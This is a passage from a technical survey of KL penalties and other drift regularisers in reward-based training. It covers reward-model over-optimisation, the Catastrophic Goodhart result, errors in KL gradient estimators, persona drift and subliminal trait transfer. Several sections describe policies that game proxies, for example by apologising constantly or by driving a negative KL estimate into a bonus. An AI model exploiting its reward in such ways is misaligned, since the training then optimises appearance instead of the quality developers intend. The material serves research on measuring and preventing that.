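When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model. Some of the confidence experiments above used such a penalty, which could delay collapse but not prevent it. The standard drift metric for the penalty is KL divergence. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the most popular regulariser in most implementations of that method (RLHF) as of 2026. RLHF first trains a reward model on people's choices between answers, then trains a language model to score well on it.

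Developers want the KL penalty to keep outputs similar to those the reward model scores accurately, and to preserve abilities the reward does not measure.

### The objective and its solution

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is

KL(model ‖ reference) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y, p(y) is the model's probability of producing y, and p_ref(y) is the reference model's. It is the average, over the model's own outputs, of how much more probable each output has become on a log scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In practice developers also average it over the training prompts.

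This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each output the probability

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(reward(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution takes the reference model's distribution and gives more weight to outputs with higher reward. A smaller β makes the reweighting more extreme. An output that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

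Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A has a reward of 0 and a true quality of 0, and answer B has 1 for both. The reward model overrates answer C, which has a reward of 3 but a true quality of −1. The table shows the optimal model for three values of β.

| | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
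| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.21 | 2.07 | −0.28 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.51 | 2.98 | −0.98 |

On the reference model's outputs, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.69, so the reward looks like a reasonable metric. Training on the reward improves quality slightly when the KL penalty is strong, but reduces quality below its starting level when the penalty is weaker.

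*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a formula that explains why the correlation was a poor guide. At the optimum, the change in average quality equals the covariance between quality and the reweighting factor e^(reward/β)/Z, calculated over the reference model's outputs. In the example, this covariance is 0.07 when β is 1 and −0.56 when β is 0.5. As β shrinks, the factor concentrates weight on the few outputs with the highest rewards. The change in average quality then depends on whether those outputs are good, which the ordinary correlation barely reflects because they are so rare.

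### What KL leaves out

KL measures how much the model's distribution has changed, regardless of the change's effect. If answer C had been excellent, moving its probability from 1% to 59% would have produced the same KL. Behaviour can also change seriously while KL stays low. If a model starts giving a dangerous answer once in 100 responses instead of once in a million, its KL rises by only about 0.08 nats. The insulin controller described earlier had a similar problem.

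KL can also be high when quality hasn't changed, for example when a model adopts different but equally good phrasing. The same KL can therefore accompany different amounts of harm, and developers can only find out by experiment how quality changes with KL for a particular reward and training method.

### The gold and proxy experiments of 2022

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judgement and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels and kept the rest for testing.

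They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was to choose the best of n answers by proxy score (best-of-n selection), and the other was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d standing for the square root of KL, these curves fitted the gold score well:

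best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second where log d = a/b − 1. Past the peak, further optimisation makes the answers worse by the gold standard. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks were later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

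Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Simple noise, like that in the example of the 1,000 candidates, cannot fully explain the curves, because it would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy being less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data.

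The gold score is still only the output of a reward model. Real labels also differ from what people want, and an experiment that treats its labeller as perfect cannot measure that difference.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal harm

For best-of-n selection, KL depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of n answers from the reference model gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. If u is an answer's rank among all possible answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then u is uniformly distributed for a random answer and has density n × u^(n−1) for the best of n. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n answers.

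Best-of-n stays close to the reference model even with thousands of candidates, because its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model that the previous update produced, and Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needed much more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score, and also much more for the score to fall by the same amount afterwards. A KL of 10 nats might be well past the peak for best-of-n but well before it for reinforcement learning.

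The two methods look more alike when their gold scores are compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning even reached a slightly higher peak gold score. This suggests that some of its KL comes from changes that affect neither score.

In a newer study with similar results, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence and compared it with what common methods achieve in safety training and summarisation. Best-of-n came close to this maximum. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods, fell well short, as did DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

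### What the penalty did to the gold score

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths to reinforcement learning. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as that of stopping training earlier.

KL remained a good drift metric here, since the gold score depended on KL whether or not training penalised it. The proxy became less trustworthy, because the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score. A developer who compared a penalised and an unpenalised run by their proxy rewards at equal KL would have preferred the penalised one, even though its gold score was no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, so it doesn't show that KL penalties never improve quality.

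### Over-optimisation in later studies

The same pattern occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. A correction that discouraged long answers did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

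How much KL a reward model can support depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward can be at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of preference comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the reference model can't increase the attainable gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers.

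Under this law, the KL budget grows slowly with more data. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, only about doubles log M, which would support about twice the KL and a gain about 40% larger.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%. The results therefore support slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from the reference model. They did not use the proxies to train a model, and KL behaves differently during training.

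*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case of exploitation during training. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, so the language model learned to apologise all the time, and training collapsed.

Training a reward model on better labels doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models to score each step of a mathematical solution. One learned from correct labels for each step, and the other learned without labels, from a language model's own probabilities for whether a step was right. During reinforcement learning, the policy quickly exploited the model trained on correct labels. It exploited the one trained without labels less often and less severely, though the two were about equally good at choosing among finished solutions.

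### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In the three-answer example, a large gain in reward required a fairly large KL. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL, with no gain in quality.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The proof raises the probability of rewards above some threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and slightly lowers the probability of all other rewards. The average reward then rises by at least about c, because the model gets a reward above t with probability c/t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(new probability / old probability). With a heavy tail, this shrinks to zero as t grows.

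The table applies the construction with c = 10 to a heavy tail, where the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Tail | Threshold t | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Light | 1,000 | e^(−1,000) | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 |
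| Light | 1,000,000 | e^(−1,000,000) | 0.00001 | 10 | 10.0 |

In the second row, the model behaves exactly like the reference model in all but one of 100,000 responses, yet its average reward is 15 higher. Larger values of c raise the reward without limit. If true quality has a light tail, such a small KL divergence can hardly change its average, even though the reward is much higher.

The theorem requires a reward with no upper bound, so it does not apply to rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It also shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more often increase both reward and KL, which might still improve quality. They think the failure is more likely when developers hold KL at a fixed target, because making rare exploits more extreme then raises the reward without increasing KL.

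They also prove that weakening the penalty makes quality grow without bound if errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. This may not hold if the errors depend on quality. Suppose that the reward is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, with light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality. The very highest rewards then go to mediocre answers with errors that happen to raise their scores, so hard optimisation selects those answers.

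To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

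Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would almost never have written it. Producing it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas the theorem requires a large increase in reward for a small KL divergence.

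This evidence covers two reward models and one search method, and it concerns the tails of the reward, so we can only infer the tails of the error. Within those limits, heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimisation researchers observe. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell anyway, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on quality. In the earlier example, answer C's error also reversed the result, even though its reward was only 3.

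### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can calculate KL exactly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Training programs estimate it from the texts that the model generates, usually one token at a time. Three estimates are common. With ratio standing for p/p_ref for the sampled token, they are:

- K1 = log(ratio)
- K2 = ½ × (log(ratio))²
- K3 = 1/ratio − 1 + log(ratio)

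The K1 estimator gives the right KL on average, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that its estimates vary a lot and can be negative, although true KL never is. K3 is also right on average, and its estimates usually vary less and are never negative. K2's estimates are never negative either, but their average is slightly wrong.

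An accurate estimate of KL divergence can still give the wrong gradient when a program differentiates it as a loss. Tang and Munos (2025) explain why in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the model's weights alters both the estimate for each token and how often the model samples that token. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it misses the second effect.

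The table shows this calculation for a model that chooses between two tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The gradient is with respect to the first token's logit, the raw score from which the model calculates that token's probability.

| | First token | Second token | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | | | 0.193 | 0.222 |
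| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 |

Differentiating K1 gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without limiting drift. In a small test by Tang and Munos, minimising K1 this way let the true KL increase. K2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but differentiating it gives the right gradient. Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of a different quantity, KL(reference ‖ model), which mainly penalises the model for dropping outputs that the reference model favours.

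The error in K3 can make the penalty weakest on exploits, where developers most need it. Suppose the reference model produces some output once in 1,000 responses and the model in training now produces it half the time. The correct gradient pulling the model back toward the reference is 1.73, but K3 gives only 0.50. Exploits are often outputs like this, which the reference model rarely produces and training makes common.

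GRPO became popular with K3 in its loss, and *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, reports that nearly every implementation still makes this mistake. The guide recommends moving the penalty into the reward, which training does not differentiate. K1 then gives the correct gradient on average.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

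| Estimate and position | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave better results. With a weak penalty, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. These scores don't show whether the correct penalty also reduced exploitation, because the reward was a check against the right answer and left little to exploit.

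K3 can also fail suddenly. If the model gives a token a thousandth of the reference model's probability, K3 for that token is about 992. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes rare spikes like this that derailed a language model's training, while K2 remained stable. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the software library verl reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of K2.

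Ordinary monitoring can miss errors in how the KL term is implemented. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library. A correction to the KL term used one average for a whole sequence instead of a separate value for each token. The loss fell normally and evaluation scores seemed to improve, although the gradients were wrong throughout. A contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification.

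### Rewards from a negative estimate

A model can also exploit the K1 estimate of KL when it is part of the reward. The total is reward − β × KL, so a negative estimate raises the total. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL warns that a model can learn to drive the estimate below zero, and that this may be much easier than learning the intended task.

True KL cannot be negative, so a persistently negative average estimate means that the sampled texts don't come from the distribution whose probabilities the program records. Some generation settings cause this mismatch, such as a minimum length, which stops the program from choosing the end-of-text marker until the text is long enough.

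Suppose the model puts 99% of its probability on this forbidden marker. The program must choose another token, and the model might give that token a probability of 0.005 while the reference model gives it 0.5. K1 for that token is log(0.005/0.5), or −4.6, so with β = 0.1 the model gains 0.46 in reward. It can collect this bonus at every token up to the minimum length, whatever text it produces. Hugging Face recommends turning off the minimum length and any other setting that restricts which tokens the program may choose.

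The warning is general and does not describe a particular run. The exploit also depends on K1 going negative, so the value of K3, which is never negative, would not reward it.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Developers also use KL penalties to prevent a model from losing earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides some support for this. It compares models that learned a new task through reinforcement learning with models that learned it from example answers. Both did similarly well on the new task, but the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. A model's KL from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. Reinforcement learning tended towards low-KL solutions even without an explicit penalty.

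KL divergence would be a convenient drift metric, since a developer could use it to estimate forgetting without testing every old skill. But KL and forgetting were related when both changed as by-products of learning, and penalising KL might weaken that relationship. The penalty covers only the training prompts, so training could keep the model's answers to those prompts close to the original while its answers to other prompts drift. The model's general manner or persona could also change this way, as the next section discusses.

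No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who trained Qwen with KL penalties of several strengths. Stronger penalties lowered its scores on mathematics and on science subjects outside its training. If the penalties had mainly prevented forgetting, we would expect the science scores to improve. But the researchers did not measure which earlier abilities the model had lost, and a strong penalty also limits how much learning one subject helps with another.

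Gao and colleagues' result is more encouraging, because the relationship between KL and the gold score held when they penalised KL. But the gold score measured answers to the same kind of prompts as in training, while forgetting concerns performance on other kinds. To test this directly, researchers could train models with and without the penalty, match them on new-task KL, and compare how much each had forgotten on tasks absent from training.

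## Penalties placed directly on measured drift

Some developers penalise drift that is more specific than what KL measures, such as a loss of variety in a model's images or a preference that the training data was not meant to teach. None of the studies below compares training with and without the penalty at equal measured drift, as suggested above for KL. Most do measure something that was not penalised, and two contain enough data for a partial test.

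### Image generators rewarded for staying close to the original

When developers fine-tune an image generator on a reward, its images for a given prompt tend to become more alike and drift from what the pretrained model produced. The usual safeguard is a velocity penalty. A flow model, a common kind of image generator, turns random noise into an image over many small steps. At each step, its network predicts a velocity, the direction and size of the next change. The penalty is the squared difference between the velocities that the fine-tuned and pretrained models predict for the same partly noisy image.

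This penalty acts on the path from noise to image and only indirectly on the images. If the pretrained model turns noise pattern A into a cat and pattern B into a dog, a model that swapped the two would produce the same range of images but incur a large penalty. For samplers that add Gaussian noise at each step, a suitably weighted version of the penalty equals the KL between the two models' whole paths, and the KL between their final images cannot exceed that. A small penalty therefore guarantees that the images have drifted little, though they may also have drifted little when the penalty is large. Some of the fastest training methods use a rougher weighting, which weakens this guarantee.

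*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* describes three rewards computed from the images themselves. Training adds one of these to the task reward and uses its value without differentiating it.

- **Fréchet reward.** An image scores higher if it brings the mean and covariance of the new images' features closer to those of the pretrained model's images. The features come from three encoders, including CLIP.
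- **DreamSim reward.** DreamSim is a network trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. An image scores higher if it differs from the model's other images for the same prompt.
- **MMD reward.** MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. An image's score is its average distance from the model's other new images minus its average distance from the pretrained model's images. This needs no separate encoder, because it uses the generator's own compressed version of each image.

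In a simplified example of the MMD reward, images are points on a line, and the pretrained model produces images at 0 and 10. The trained model produces three images at 10 and one at 0. The image at 0 is on average 10 away from the other new images and 5 away from the pretrained ones, so its reward is 10 − 5 = 5. Each image at 10 gets 3.3 − 5 = −1.7, so training makes the rarer image more common. If the fourth image were at 30 instead, its reward would be 20 − 25 = −5, because it lies outside the pretrained model's range. The DreamSim reward would favour such an outlier because it has no term for distance from the pretrained images.

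The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks: GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, and drawing legible text. Drift grows as training continues, so they compared runs at equal reward, using the first checkpoint in each run to reach a set score. Every run kept the velocity penalty.

The table shows averages over three runs at a GenEval score of 0.96. Drift is the Fréchet distance from the pretrained model's images for the same prompt. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt. The pretrained model's diversity was 0.302.

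| Added to the velocity penalty | Drift (Inception) | Drift (DINOv2) | Diversity (OpenCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 1,066 | 0.174 |
| MMD reward | 111 | 992 | 0.196 |
| Fréchet reward | 112 | 994 | 0.193 |
| DreamSim reward | 114 | Not counted | 0.225 |

All three rewards reduced drift and increased diversity, but even the DreamSim reward recovered only about 40% of the lost diversity. A stronger velocity penalty could not replace them on this task, because with it at least one of the three runs failed to reach 0.96.

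On the text task, the Fréchet reward lowered Inception drift from 137 to 121. A stronger velocity penalty alone lowered it almost as much, to 122, with a slightly lower average reward (0.95 instead of 0.96).

The DreamSim reward again recovered about 40% of the lost diversity when the researchers tested the GenEval models on DrawBench, a separate collection of prompts. Its benefit therefore extended beyond prompts like those in training.

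### Which evaluation metrics still count

The table is missing an entry because the researchers excluded any evaluation metric whose encoder was the same as one in the reward, or closely related to it. The DreamSim reward uses the DINO encoder, so they excluded DINO-based diversity and distances based on DINOv2, a later model from the same family. For the Fréchet reward, which uses CLIP, they kept diversity based on OpenCLIP. They argue that the OpenCLIP network differs enough because it is a different size, learned from different data and had extra training on visual similarity.

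The rule applies only to encoders, so a reward and a metric can still use similar formulas. The Fréchet reward and the drift metric both compare only means and covariances, so both have the weakness shown in the coin-flip example. The DreamSim reward and the diversity metric both average the same kind of distance between images. Human judgements of variety would have been a more independent check, but the study includes none.

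The struck-out figures still allow a partial test of the metric. On the text task, the DreamSim reward raised diversity by 22% when measured with DINO, which was part of the reward, and by 17% when measured with OpenCLIP, which was not. Most of the gain therefore carried over to OpenCLIP, and the difference is small enough to be chance. But the trained model's images were more varied than the pretrained model's only when measured with DINO (0.355 against 0.307). With OpenCLIP, they were less varied (0.224 against 0.258), so a developer who looked only at DINO would have thought that no diversity had been lost.

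Ordinary quality scores would not have shown the loss of diversity. In runs with a weak velocity penalty, the score from the preference predictor ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 within 30 steps, while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward scores each image separately, so it cannot show that a model keeps producing nearly the same picture.

### Persona drift under different objectives

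Fine-tuning can also change a language model's persona, even when the training data is harmless. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on the same data. One was ordinary training on example answers, and another added a KL penalty to it. A third, ORPO, instead added a term that makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one, using pairs of safe and unsafe answers.

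They then gave the models a questionnaire about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and measured the probability each model assigned to answers that fit those traits. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K maths problems, ordinary training clearly raised the scores at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. With a KL penalty or ORPO, the scores did not change significantly at any amount of training. The questionnaire was not part of any training objective, so it served as a held-out check. The result fits the idea that a KL penalty limits persona drift.

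The evidence for KL as a measure of persona drift is weaker. ORPO kept the persona equally stable without measuring drift from a reference model. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, so even a KL of 10 nats would have added just 0.01 to the loss. (The printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would reward drift, but this is probably a misprint.) Models trained with the KL penalty also improved less at their tasks. Vennemeyer and colleagues matched models by amount of training, not accuracy, so some of the stability may come from learning less.

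KL did less well on a second held-out check. The researchers tried five jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and averaged the success rate over all amounts of training. On GSM8K, the rate was 11.5% for models trained with KL, the highest of the six objectives, compared with 8.5% for ordinary training and 6.8% for ORPO. On the other three datasets, the six objectives were within two percentage points of one another.

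Vennemeyer and colleagues nevertheless describe KL as slowing the rise in vulnerability during training. Both findings can be true if the KL models were more vulnerable early on. Either way, a stable questionnaire score did not mean the model resisted jailbreaks better, and the researchers warn against treating such a score as evidence that overall alignment is intact.

Persona drift can also be measured from a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions both as their usual selves and as up to 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant. The axis is the difference between a model's average activations in the two conditions. A response's position on this axis shows how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. Lu and colleagues used it mainly to track drift within a conversation, not drift caused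 by fine-tuning.

In one experiment, a model was asked to play a role in its first response and then asked a harmful question. Harmful answers were more common when the first response was further from the assistant persona (correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). But distance does not distinguish good characters from bad ones. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

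Lu and colleagues also limited drift in two of the models while they were running. Whenever an activation's position on the axis fell below a threshold, they moved it back up to the threshold. This cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability benchmarks. The method changes no weights, so the result does not show what would happen if training penalised the same measure. A model trained that way might keep its position on the axis while its persona changed in ways the axis does not capture. Lu and colleagues leave training-time methods as an open problem.

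### A corridor for transmitted traits

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained on a measure of drift towards a particular trait to prevent subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a teacher model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way.

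Their drift measure uses a fixed set of questions and candidate answers. Before training, they build it in three steps:

1. They give the original model some system prompts that express the trait and some that are neutral.
2. For each question, they subtract the average log-probability of the neutral answers from that of the answers that express the trait.
3. They find a weighted combination of these differences that separates the trait prompts from the neutral ones.

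The drift d is the change in this combination since training began. Liu and colleagues call it a probe coordinate, although it reads the model's output probabilities and not its internal activations. The penalty is

λ × [max(0, d − h)² + max(0, −h − d)²]

which is zero while d stays between −h and h, a band they call the corridor. They set h to one standard error of the original model's score, estimated from its variation across questions. If h were 0.1, a drift of 0.05 would cost nothing, and a drift of 0.3 in either direction would cost 0.04λ. Training differentiates this penalty, so the gradient passes through the metric.

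They measured behaviour separately, using the models' free-form answers. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct expressed each trait, alongside the measured drift.

| Trait | Original model | Ordinary training | With corridor | Drift, ordinary | Drift, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% | 7.39 | −0.01 |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.89 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% | 2.94 | 0.18 |
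| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% | 3.45 | −0.01 |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% | 12.18 | −0.08 |
| Harmful answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% | 1.60 | 0.00 |

The penalty held drift near zero, and behaviour mostly stayed unchanged too. Accuracy on the number task hardly changed for Qwen but fell by about four percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the animal experiments. The free band does not seem essential, since an ordinary squared penalty on d worked equally well for owls.

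Behaviour sometimes changed with little or no measured drift. Qwen still gave harmful answers 6.4% of the time with no measured drift, although the original model gave none. Its preference for tigers also fell well below the original level with almost no measured drift.

The remaining harmful answers are less surprising because the metric was only loosely related to them even without a penalty. Liu and colleagues sorted the training data into six groups by how strongly it favoured the trait, then trained a model on each group without the penalty. Two of the models scored 2.17 on the harmful-behaviour measure, but one gave harmful answers 33% of the time and the other 13%. For owls, the measure matched behaviour more closely.

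In the most direct test of the metric's validity, Liu and colleagues penalised drift on one set of questions, then measured it on that set and two others with different wording. These runs are separate from those above, and the owl preference after ordinary training was lower than in the earlier runs.

| Training | Drift on set A | Drift on set B | Drift on set C | Owl preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
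| Ordinary | 8.32 | 8.11 | 6.68 | 15.4% |
| Corridor on set A | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.12 | 2.0% |
| Corridor on set B | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.0% |
| Corridor on set C | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.9% |

After training with the penalty on set A, the drift appeared to be gone when measured on set A, but set C still showed 17% of the drift that ordinary training had caused. The penalised metric therefore understated the remaining drift. Most of the reduction was real, however, since it also appeared on differently worded questions and in behaviour.

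It is less clear that the penalty works by blocking the owl preference specifically. A control experiment used a meaningless measure, built from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled. Penalising it lowered the owl preference to 2.5%, almost as far as penalising the real measure did, while drift on the real measure was still 1.91. Penalising a random direction unrelated to the owl measure left the preference at 13.0%. The penalty may therefore work partly by keeping the model's answers about animals stable in general.

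A KL penalty could also suppress harmful answers, but the only setting that did better than the corridor, bringing them down to 3.6%, lowered accuracy on the number task from 99.9% to 87.6%. The corridor lowers accuracy less because it restricts only one known trait, but this means a developer has to know in advance which traits to look for. In a run where the teacher had both the owl preference and the harmful behaviour, a joint corridor suppressed both. Liu and colleagues leave open whether longer training would let a trait return in a form that the measure misses.

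### Attention entropy in CLIP

CLIP learned to match images with text, so it can sort photographs into categories without training on those categories, which is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning it on one kind of image often damages this ability. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) tested whether changes in attention indicate the damage. CLIP's image network divides an image into 49 patches and gives each one an attention weight when it summarises the image. The entropy of these weights is 3.89 if attention is spread evenly and zero if it all goes to one patch. The drift metric is the percentage change in entropy from the pretrained model.

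Xia fine-tuned CLIP 80 times on satellite images or pet photographs, with no penalty on attention. Runs that kept attention broader (higher in entropy) also kept more zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images. The correlation was 0.61 for the satellite runs and 0.90 for the pet runs. But half of the runs updated the whole image network and half used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. LoRA preserved both entropy and accuracy better on average, so the choice of fine-tuning method may explain part of the correlation.

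In a smaller experiment on satellite images, Xia added penalties meant to keep attention broad. Without a penalty, entropy fell by 0.14%. With one, it rose by 0.09% to 0.86%, and accuracy on the satellite images fell slightly. None of the penalties had a significant effect after Xia applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows because each test is another chance of a lucky result.

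That analysis compared the layers of single models. A separate comparison, with three runs per condition, found much clearer differences for two of the penalties (p = 0.002 and p = 0.0002). Both would remain significant after correction for all seven settings in the experiment, so the penalties probably did move entropy, though three runs is few.

Changing entropy may not have helped CLIP keep its zero-shot ability. In the unpenalised run, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 60.2% to 12.7% while entropy barely changed, so a penalty would have had almost no measured drift to correct. Xia doesn't report zero-shot accuracy for the penalised models, so it is unclear whether broader attention was still associated with better transfer when models were trained to produce it.

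## Sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

A sparsity penalty limits a network's internal activity rather than its drift. The best-studied examples are in sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to make a language model's activations easier to interpret. The language model stays frozen during this training, so the penalty affects only the autoencoder.

For each token, a layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model in most of the studies below, the list has 2,304 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, often with 16,000 to 65,000 entries. Each entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction in the space of activations and a strength that varies from token to token. An encoder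 calculates the strengths h from the activations x. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. The standard training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths multiplied by λ. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could cut the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

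### Two stand-ins in one penalty

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't train an autoencoder directly to find them. They rely on the hypothesis that the model represents each concept as a direction and that only a few concepts apply to any one token. The activations for "Canada", for example, might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". If the hypothesis is right, a dictionary that can rebuild each token's activations from a few entries should contain those concepts.

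The goal is a dictionary of the model's real concepts, and the number of active latents is a proxy for it. Researchers call the average number per token L0. A count has no useful gradient, so training uses the L1 penalty as a proxy for L0. Each proxy causes its own problem.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity does produce interpretable latents, but also describe known problems with sparsity as a proxy for interpretability.

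### Shrinkage

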